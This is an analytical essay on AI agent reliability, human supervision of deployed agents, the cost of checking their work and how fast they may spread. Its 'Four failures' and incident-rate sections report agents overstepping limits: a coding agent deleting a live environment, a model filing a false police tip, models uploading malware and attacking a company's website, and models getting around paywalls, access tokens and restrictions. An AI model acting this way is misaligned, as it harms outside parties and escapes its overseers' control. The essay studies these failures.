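Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who had led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, described progress from demonstration to product as a "march of nines" in Patel's late 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He later came to think that coding agents basically worked.

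If each nine takes an amount of work w, the failure rate after total work W is

failure rate = 10^(-W/w).

Reliability is often counted in nines, with 90% as one nine, 99% as two and 99.9% as three. The second nine adds nine percentage points and the third adds less than one, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time can look nearly finished when most of the work lies ahead. If each nine takes the same amount of work, a product that needs five nines (99.999%) is a fifth done at 90%. If the first nine took two years, the remaining four would take eight more years.

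The rule doesn't specify how long each nine takes, but agents may gain one fairly quickly. If the failure rate is constant, each doubling of the time horizon halves an agent's chance of failing at a given short task. A nine, or tenfold cut in failures, then needs 3.3 doublings, which would take 12 months at METR's current rate. Under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6, each doubling cuts failures by only about a third, so a nine would take 20 months. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated about two years per nine.

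These estimates assume that the trend in the middle of the curve also applies near its top. This is doubtful because models still occasionally fail at trivially easy tasks, and longer horizons may not eliminate these failures. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, but 80% is still well below 99%.

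### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a long enough record to test the rule. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for 98% of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Karpathy recalled that his ride in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014 was faultless and made the product seem close. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 25 years after the drive across the country and about six years after Karpathy's ride.

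The number of disengagements Waymo reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles is a rough measure of its progress between demonstration and large-scale deployment. A disengagement is when the test driver or the system itself ends self-driving because of a fault or for safety.

| Reporting period | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
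| December 2015 to November 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| December 2019 to November 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |

The rate improved 24-fold in about five years, or roughly one nine (a tenfold improvement) every 3.7 years. It improved fourfold between the first two periods, a pace of one nine in under two years, then sixfold over the next four years, a pace of one nine in more than five years.

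Waymo's disengagement data fit the view that later nines of reliability are no easier to reach than early ones, but they can't show that each nine costs the same, because Waymo's spending on each is not public. The company also decided which disengagements to report, and moving tests to busier streets would make progress look slower than it was. The number of nines also depends on the unit. One disengagement in 1,244 miles is three nines per mile (about 99.9% reliability), but only two per ten-mile trip (about 99%).

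By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Twelve years after Karpathy's ride, the technology was in dependable commercial use, but it still provided only a tiny share of the billions of car trips Americans make every week.

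Waymo had a good average record but still had a setback on freeways, which it had opened to public riders a year earlier. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. This was a failure of robustness, in Rabanser and colleagues' terms, because the cars could handle ordinary freeway traffic but not an unusual closure. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

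Reliability explains only part of the long wait for self-driving cars. Waymo also had to build a fleet, map each city and get permits, whereas a software company can give a new agent to a million customers in a day. Self-driving cars are therefore a better guide to how long the final gains in reliability can take than to how fast a reliable agent will spread.

### When mistakes are cheap

A car's mistake can kill someone within seconds, but many mistakes in code and office work are easy to catch and undo, so agents may not need many nines of reliability before people use them widely. Karpathy made a similar point in the interview, saying that the gap between demonstration and product is largest in work where failure can do very serious harm. He included production software, where one bad line can expose users' data, but not casual programming.

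Rabanser and colleagues say that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much autonomy it has. They think coding assistants could spread despite their inconsistency because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes. Checking the agent's version takes 10 minutes and catches every mistake, and the employee then redoes the failed tasks by hand. Without a check, each mistake later takes the firm 10 hours to fix. The table shows the average time saved per task, including a case where each unnoticed mistake takes 100 hours to fix.

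| Agent's success rate | Saved with a check | Saved without a check, 10-hour mistakes | Saved without a check, 100-hour mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38 minutes | Loses 60 minutes | Loses 19 hours |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 0 | Loses 9 hours |
| 99% | 49 minutes | 54 minutes | 0 |
| 99.9% | 50 minutes | 59 minutes | 54 minutes |

If the firm checks the agent's work, the agent is already worth using at 80% reliability, and higher reliability adds little. Without checks, the firm breaks even at 90% if each mistake loses it 10 hours, and at 99% if each loses it 100. Each tenfold rise in the hours lost requires a tenfold drop in the failure rate. Agents can therefore come into wide use under supervision long before they are dependable without it. Programmers, for example, can adopt supervised agents years before anyone should trust the same agents to make payments alone.

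The objection holds for supervised work if checking is quick and thorough, which becomes harder as the volume grows. An agent that processes 1,000 invoices with 99% success makes about 10 mistakes, and a clerk who doesn't know where they are has to check all 1,000. If the agent reliably reported low confidence when it was wrong, the clerk could check perhaps 50. But this requires good discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, which has not improved on GAIA's open-ended tasks.

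## Failures and human supervision in live use

A deployment is supervised if a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect, and unsupervised if people check it only afterwards or not at all. A support agent might answer questions about delivery times unsupervised but need a clerk's approval for every refund.

AI agents can be heavily used even under human supervision. Claude Code's default settings require users to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

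### What agents in production look like

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies build and run agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, about a quarter of which served at least tens of thousands of people a day.

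Most of these agents had little freedom. Sixty-eight percent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, completes each stage by itself but always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and its team confined it to an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

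Teams also chose uses where they had time to check the agents' work. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work in the background, and some processed requests hourly or overnight. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they started there because mistakes would do less harm and experts were close by. Some agents could only read data, including one that investigated faults in live software and wrote bug reports, which engineers acted on.

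74% of respondents said they evaluated results with human checks, 52% with a language model acting as a judge, and 42% with fixed rules (they could pick several). These answers include checks during development, so 74% is not the share of results that people review. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people check results. Typically, the model gave a confidence score for each answer, experts reviewed those with low scores, and the team checked a random sample of the rest.

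The percentages are rough because only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. Even in a random sample, the margins of error would be about 12 and 15 percentage points, and this sample was not random, since many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey closed in October 2025, just before stronger models came out late that year. It is better evidence of how teams made unreliable agents useful than of how many steps agents take today.

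### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's usage data show how supervision changes as people gain experience. A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

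Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. It also compares those turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time, though it warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. The comparison is weak support for the conclusion, because users have good reason to supervise an agent that fails half the time. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But this suggests that people relaxed their supervision as the agent improved, not that they had been supervising it too closely.

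New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but people who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group even if nobody's habits changed. And someone who has turned off approvals can no longer reject an action beforehand, so a rise in interruptions doesn't show that overall control stayed the same.

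Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual tool calls made by agents that customers built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The risk is higher over a whole task, since at that rate an agent that makes 125 calls would take about one irreversible action on average. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic can't see what its customers do afterwards, so they may have later reviewed some of the calls that looked unsupervised.

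### Agents with narrow authority

Outside software, companies describe a similar division of work. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that agents at Duke Energy, an American utility, coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the electrical grid, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, the documents a bank uses to decide on a loan, and people remain responsible for the final analysis.

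A final check is more valuable when the chain of agents is long. If 75 agents each did their part correctly 99% of the time, and nothing caught their mistakes, only 47% of the memos (0.99^75) would be free of errors. If each agent were correct 99.9% of the time, 93% would be. A real chain may do better, because some agents can check others, or worse, because one wrong number can cause errors in the work of every later agent.

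Lorica relies on an Amazon press release for Duke and a Google Cloud blog post for DBS. Amazon and Google sell the technology involved, and Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies using the agents. The descriptions are probably accurate about who makes the final decision, since neither vendor has an obvious reason to understate what its agents do, but they are weaker evidence that the agents work well.

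Companies can limit what an agent may do without giving it a fixed script. The ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people, but lets its AI support agents decide how to handle others. A Lyft employee told Lorica that overly scripted agents can't cope with situations their developers didn't foresee. Preparation can take a long time under either approach. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent for fans.

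### Four failures

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief and affected only one service, for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted it about the problem. It blames a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, with no required review by a second engineer. AWS introduced such safeguards afterwards.

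Both explanations can be right. Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it. But a firm that gives an agent a human operator's access also relies on it to pause before deleting a live system, as most operators would.

Eight months later, another AWS team described using Kiro on live systems under much tighter limits. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call read it and decided what to do. Almost 97% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Somarouthu works on Kiro and chose a flattering example, but the design removes the main danger seen in the December incident.

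Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. One locked shoppers out of checkout, account details and prices for six hours. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and that someone then deleted the reference. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate advice, not faulty AI-written code. An executive's email, quoted in another Fortune (2026) article, proposed that senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

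The clearest account of an agent's failure comes from a test on 18 July 2026, in which Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

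The tip did little damage, because the police site had marked it as spam and investigators never received it. Nobody at the police department knew about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, and said it was changing its training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw or got around a paywall or access token, and describes the real-world impact as minimal.

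Anthropic considers an earlier set of failures much more serious. In tests of hacking ability, it told models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic notified the affected organisations.

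The police tip and the attacks show what can happen when an agent has access to real systems and nobody checks each action first. In both cases the agents were following instructions that were wrong or left out something important, and a customer can easily write instructions like that too. Neither case happened while a customer was using the agent, so they provide little evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave.

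### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A list of incidents leaves out successful runs, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI-written code. That figure is a share of organisations, so it doesn't show how often AI-written code changes cause outages.

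Suppose every organisation makes n AI-written changes, and each change has the same independent chance p of causing an outage. The share of organisations with at least one outage is then 1 - (1 - p)^n. For this share to equal 80%, p must be 15% if each organisation makes 10 changes, 0.16% if it makes 1,000, and 0.016% if it makes 10,000. The 80% figure is therefore consistent with very different failure rates per change. As agents write more code, the share of organisations with an outage will rise even if each change becomes somewhat safer.

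The choice of what to count matters just as much when a total is available. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents of models hacking into other organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs. The later search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one per 120 million transcripts. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the search covered many more transcripts. Neither rate measures how often customers' agents cause such incidents, and both are accurate only if the searches found every case.

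A low rate per model response can also understate the share of tasks affected, because an agent may produce many responses per task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. If the rate were 0.01% and each task took 200 responses, up to 2% of tasks could contain such an attempt. At the same rate, Google's operating system project, which made 15,314 model calls, would contain one or two attempts on average.

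To show that AI-written changes are riskier than human-written ones, a company would need the outage rate for both, ideally on systems of similar importance, because software also fails when agents aren't involved. In November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of a day. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) notes that the company said AI agents had nothing to do with it. Microsoft's initial report traced the outage to a bug in a fix it had shipped in July.

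Anthropic's data on interruptions come closer to a failure rate from live use. Users interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience, and 32% of the interruptions in a sample were to provide missing technical context or corrections. If that share applies to experienced users, they interrupted about 3% of turns to provide context or corrections. The share of turns with a mistake could be much higher, because many users wait until the agent has finished before correcting it. It could also be lower, because missing context sometimes means the user's request was incomplete.

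Companies could calculate better rates from their own records, such as the share of merged code changes that are later reversed, the share of an agent's orders that are refunded, or the share of its cases that it passes to a person. But reversals miss faults that nobody notices, and an agent that passes on a difficult case may be doing what it should. Insurance claims would leave out losses too small to claim for. The public also doesn't see mistakes that human reviewers catch, because these never become incidents.

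### What checking costs

Take again a task that an employee can do by hand in 60 minutes, but suppose that reviewing the agent's version takes 15 minutes instead of 10. If the employee has to redo one result in five, the average time per task is

15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes.

The agent therefore saves 33 minutes, or 55%, even though it fails a fifth of the time. If a task takes h minutes by hand, review takes r minutes and a share e of the results needs redoing by hand, the average time per task with the agent is r + eh minutes, so the agent saves time only if r is less than (1 - e)h. In this example, the saving would disappear if review took 48 minutes, or if review still took 15 minutes but three in four results needed redoing.

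| Review time | 5% redone | 20% redone | 50% redone | 75% redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 | 17 | 35 | 50 |
| 15 minutes | 18 | 27 | 45 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 33 | 42 | 60 | 75 |
| 48 minutes | 51 | 60 | 78 | 93 |

The table gives the average minutes of human work per task, so any figure above 60 means that using the agent wastes time. Once failures are fairly rare, review takes up most of the human time. Cutting failures from 20% to 5% saves 9 minutes per task, while cutting review from 15 minutes to 5 saves 10. A clear summary of what the agent did, with links to its evidence, could therefore help as much as a considerably better model. The calculation leaves out the time the employee spends explaining the task, which adds to the total.

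The calculation also assumes that review catches every mistake. If the reviewer misses one bad result in ten, two tasks in every hundred go wrong unnoticed. Review and rework then take an average of just under 26 minutes per task, which leaves a saving of 34 minutes before counting the time needed to fix missed mistakes. The firm still saves time if each missed mistake takes less than about 28 hours to fix, but it would lose a great deal if one of them were a deleted customer database.

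Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed review only the doubtful results, which can save more time. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong, and a judging model flags 30 results, including 15 of the bad ones. Reviewing those 30 and redoing the 15 takes 22.5 hours, compared with 45 hours for reviewing all 100 and redoing the 20. But five mistakes get through, so selective review is better only if each of them does less harm, on average, than the loss of 4.5 hours of work. That might be true of a badly formatted report but not of a payment to the wrong supplier.

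### When a firm can stop checking

Supervised use produces the evidence a firm needs before it can stop supervising. An agent with a true failure rate of p has a (1 - p)^n chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure. This chance falls to 5% after about 3/p tasks, so a firm that sees no failures in that many tasks can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Establishing 99% reliability therefore takes about 300 consecutive successes, and establishing 99.9% takes about 3,000. If one task fails, establishing 99.9% takes about 4,700 tasks in total.

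An agent that does 20 tasks a working day takes about seven months to complete 3,000 tasks. It also has to be more reliable than the standard requires to have a good chance of passing. An agent that is exactly 99.9% reliable would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure only one time in 20, while one that is 99.99% reliable would do so about three times in four.

The evidence applies only to the agent and tasks the firm tested. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break agents that worked with old ones, so some teams keep older models running. A firm that adopts every new model may have to restart its count several times before it reaches 3,000.

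## Whether agents will keep spreading faster than earlier technologies

A firm that restarts its checks with every new model will be slow to let agents work alone, however fast the models improve. Delays like this are central to the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to spread, as those did.

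Narayanan and Kapoor argue that somebody has to build an application before a better model is useful to anyone. People and organisations then change how they work at human speed. Where mistakes have serious consequences, applications improve only through real-world experience, which builds up slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that wide effects on the economy would take decades even if AI research sped up without limit. To refute them, a critic has to show that one of these steps is wrong or has become much shorter, not just that models have improved.

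### From a capability to a product

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. The tasks where AI would change the profession most, such as preparing legal filings, are also the hardest to test because they have no single correct answer. A product also needs software around its model. Social media recommendation systems run on general machine-learning models, but the software around them can come to about a million lines of code.

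Agents now write much of that kind of software themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, points out that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code and that some companies write very little code by hand. An agent can also do part of its own integration, which was mostly a programmer's job in early 2025. It can read the manual for a firm's accounting system, write the code that connects to the system and test the connection.

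This objection largely holds for writing code, but it is weaker for deciding what the code should do. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and an agent can't program a rule that nobody has told it about. The companies that sell AI seem to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. Microsoft plans to place 6,000 engineers and specialists with customers. Sellers probably wouldn't pay for so many people if agents could fit themselves into a business. Agents could need less of this help if they get good at interviewing staff about how the work is done.

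### The speed of people and organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor, which took about four decades to raise productivity in factories. But agents need no new buildings or wiring. They run on phones, laptops and cloud accounts that people already have, often under contracts their employers have already signed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons than even the personal computer, because they took off within years. It adds that surveys of adults miss the businesses that connect their software directly to a model.

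Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute that existing devices shorten the wait for access. In their guide they write that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" to mean roughly that people can get the product. They care about how many people use it, for how long and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Those figures are old, but they show that serious use can change slowly even when overall use is high.

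ChatGPT's later growth weakens another of their examples. They argued that its early growth came from curious people trying it out and slowed sharply once those people had done so, with users rising only from 100 million to 200 million over the next year. By September 2025, the month they published the guide, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

Hours of use, the measure they prefer, also work better for chatbots than for agents. If an agent processes invoices overnight, no worker will report an hour spent using AI, even though the agent has done a day's work. As more agents run unattended, surveys of workers could increasingly understate how much firms use them.

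The premise is strongest where many organisations have to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the high cost of keeping it. The premise applies least to new companies, which have no old procedures to give up. If they take business from established firms, agents could spread through an industry faster than those firms adapt.

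### Uses where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models can fail in ways their makers don't foresee. For example, Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases doctors had already found.

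Real-world experience takes time to collect. The program AlphaZero learned within a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, because their makers could not safely put thousands of cars on the road until earlier versions had proved reliable.

Agents have an advantage over human trainees here, because a company that fixes a fault in one copy can fix it in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that privacy rules and customers' reluctance to share data limit how much an AI company can learn from its customers, and that lessons from one organisation may not apply in another. Both points are reasonable for hospitals and banks. But Narayanan and Kapoor also count booking travel and customer service among the tasks where errors are serious enough to slow learning,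 and companies deployed agents for both well before the agents were dependable. Meta launched Muse with travel booking, and millions of people set it up within weeks. This premise therefore seems right for fewer uses than Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, mainly those where a mistake can injure someone or can't be undone.

### Why decades

The premises explain why there should be a delay but not how long it should last. Narayanan and Kapoor get "decades" from the history of electricity, computers and the internet, so their conclusion depends on which technologies AI is compared with. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology that replaces human thought may not belong with any of these. Yet it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its main objection is that slow adoption wouldn't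 make AI a normal technology, so the two sides disagree less about how fast agents will spread than the titles of their essays suggest.

Dario Amodei expects AI to spread fast but not instantly. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. The essay also lists limits that more intelligence can't quickly remove, including slow experiments, missing data, and human laws and habits. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites this kind of prediction as an example of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who names many of the same bottlenecks but disagrees with the paper about how quickly they will be overcome. In drug development, for instance, better models may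 find candidates faster, but clinical trials still take years unless regulators accept other evidence, such as computer simulations.

At the slow end, Lambert (2026) suggests in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that the AI revolution could take a century, because society resists change more than it did in earlier eras and AI has given most people no tangible new goods.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that his and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the barriers outside the laboratory would remain.

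Generative AI reached half of American adults in two and a half years, so "decades" is already wrong as an estimate of how long widespread use takes. It remains plausible for heavy use at work, since on the current trend AI would be involved in half of US work hours in 10 to 35 years.

### What falling prices can change

A cheaper agent is worth trying on more tasks, and its user can afford to run it several times or have a second agent check the result. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, or about 47% a quarter. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score over time on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less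 than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of about 75 a year, compared with 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

If the cost of long agent tasks followed the same trend, the operating system that cost $916.92 to build in May 2026 would cost about $71 a year later and $5 after two years. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it would cost about $195 and then $42. A task far beyond the budget of a $20 subscription could become affordable within a few years. But Roodman and Bye did not measure long agent tasks, and estimates vary widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.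 It also finds that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, which can happen if people keep moving to newer models that do more computing per question. A firm that always wants the best agent may therefore find that its bill falls little.

For supervised work, the model is often a small part of the cost. Suppose a task uses $2 of computing and 27 minutes of an employee's time for review and corrections, at $60 an hour. The total is $29. If the price of computing falls 13-fold, the total falls to $27.15, a saving of 6%. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of retries, checks and human approval "the price of trust", and expected it to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the decline came from investors covering AI companies' losses. If much of it did, some of the decline could reverse.

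Computing supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that hardware could soon support nearly 2 billion agents if they ran on cheap models. This estimate does not measure demand, but it suggests that computing supply need not limit how many people use simple agents. The most capable agents may remain scarce for longer.

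### Unused ability or unreliability

Low use of agents may reflect an overhang, meaning that models can do more than users ask of them, or it may reflect agents making too many mistakes. Low use alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If the overhang is large, use could rise quickly without better models, as people learn what agents can do and firms give them access. If people hold back because of mistakes, wider use has to wait for better agents.

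The research firm Forrester believes there is an overhang, meaning that the technology has arrived but companies aren't ready for it. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, three quarters of business leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had them in meaningful production beyond simple chatbots. Forrester sells advice on getting ready, which gives it an interest in this conclusion. One of the obstacles it lists is the cost of logging every action an agent takes and defending it to an auditor. Companies need such records partly because agents make mistakes, so this obstacle is only partly a failure of readiness.

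Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. GPT-5, released in August 2025, automatically applied more reasoning when a question needed it, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. The ability had already been available, but most people hadn't selected it. The increase doesn't show how much users had been missing, since many everyday questions don't need a long chain of reasoning.

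Tests on open-ended work suggest that agents may not keep spreading faster than earlier technologies. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they asked leading agents to carry out AI research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

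Success rates from ordinary use don't show whether agents could take on more work, because people choose which tasks to hand over. Suppose staff give an agent 20 of their 100 monthly tasks and it completes 19 correctly. We can't infer from that 95% success rate how it would do on the other 80. To find out, the firm could pick 40 of those at random, run the agent on them and have someone judge the results without knowing who did the work. If 36 met the firm's standard, the staff had been giving the agent too little work, but if only 16 did, they had been right to hold back.

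Other comparisons can separate the two explanations as well.

| Comparison | Result if there is an overhang | Result if agents are too unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, but staff get training, access or permission | Use rises and stays high | Use rises, then falls as people meet the mistakes |
| Better model, but the firm's rules and training stay the same | Use changes little | Use rises soon after the new model arrives |
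| Agent tries a random sample of tasks that staff kept | Most results meet the firm's standard | Many results fail |
| Former users explain why they stopped | They lacked access or didn't know what to use it for | Results were wrong or took too long to check |

There is evidence both that weaker models delayed the use of agents and that people have been slow to use agents that were already good enough. Use of coding agents on GitHub rose sharply soon after better models arrived in late 2025, which suggests that the quality of earlier models had limited adoption. At Microsoft, engineers with access to the same tool were much more likely to try it if their colleagues did, which suggests that some of the others could have used it sooner. Agents could probably already do more supervised work than they are used for, since a person can catch their mistakes, but there is much less room to expand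 their use in work that nobody checks. A standard that compares agents with employees, like Epoch AI's, is also stricter than many firms need for a first draft.

### The record of forecasts

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Others in the industry called 2025 the year of agents. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks Altman's prediction as missed. That seems fair if judged by visible changes in companies' output, but less fair to the claim that agents would begin to do paid work, since at least 16% of established projects on GitHub had used one by the end of October 2025.

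Andrej Karpathy objected to the slogan at the time. In the interview with Patel where he described the march of nines, he preferred "the decade of agents", because agents still couldn't learn continuously or use a computer well enough to work like an employee or an intern. Two months later, coding agents improved so much that he said they basically worked. This was faster than he had suggested in the interview, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which was about agents that could do a whole job.

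The broadest recent review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. It found that most groups made the opposite mistake from Altman and underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

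| Measure | What it concerns | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Capability | Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Capability | Most forecasters expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
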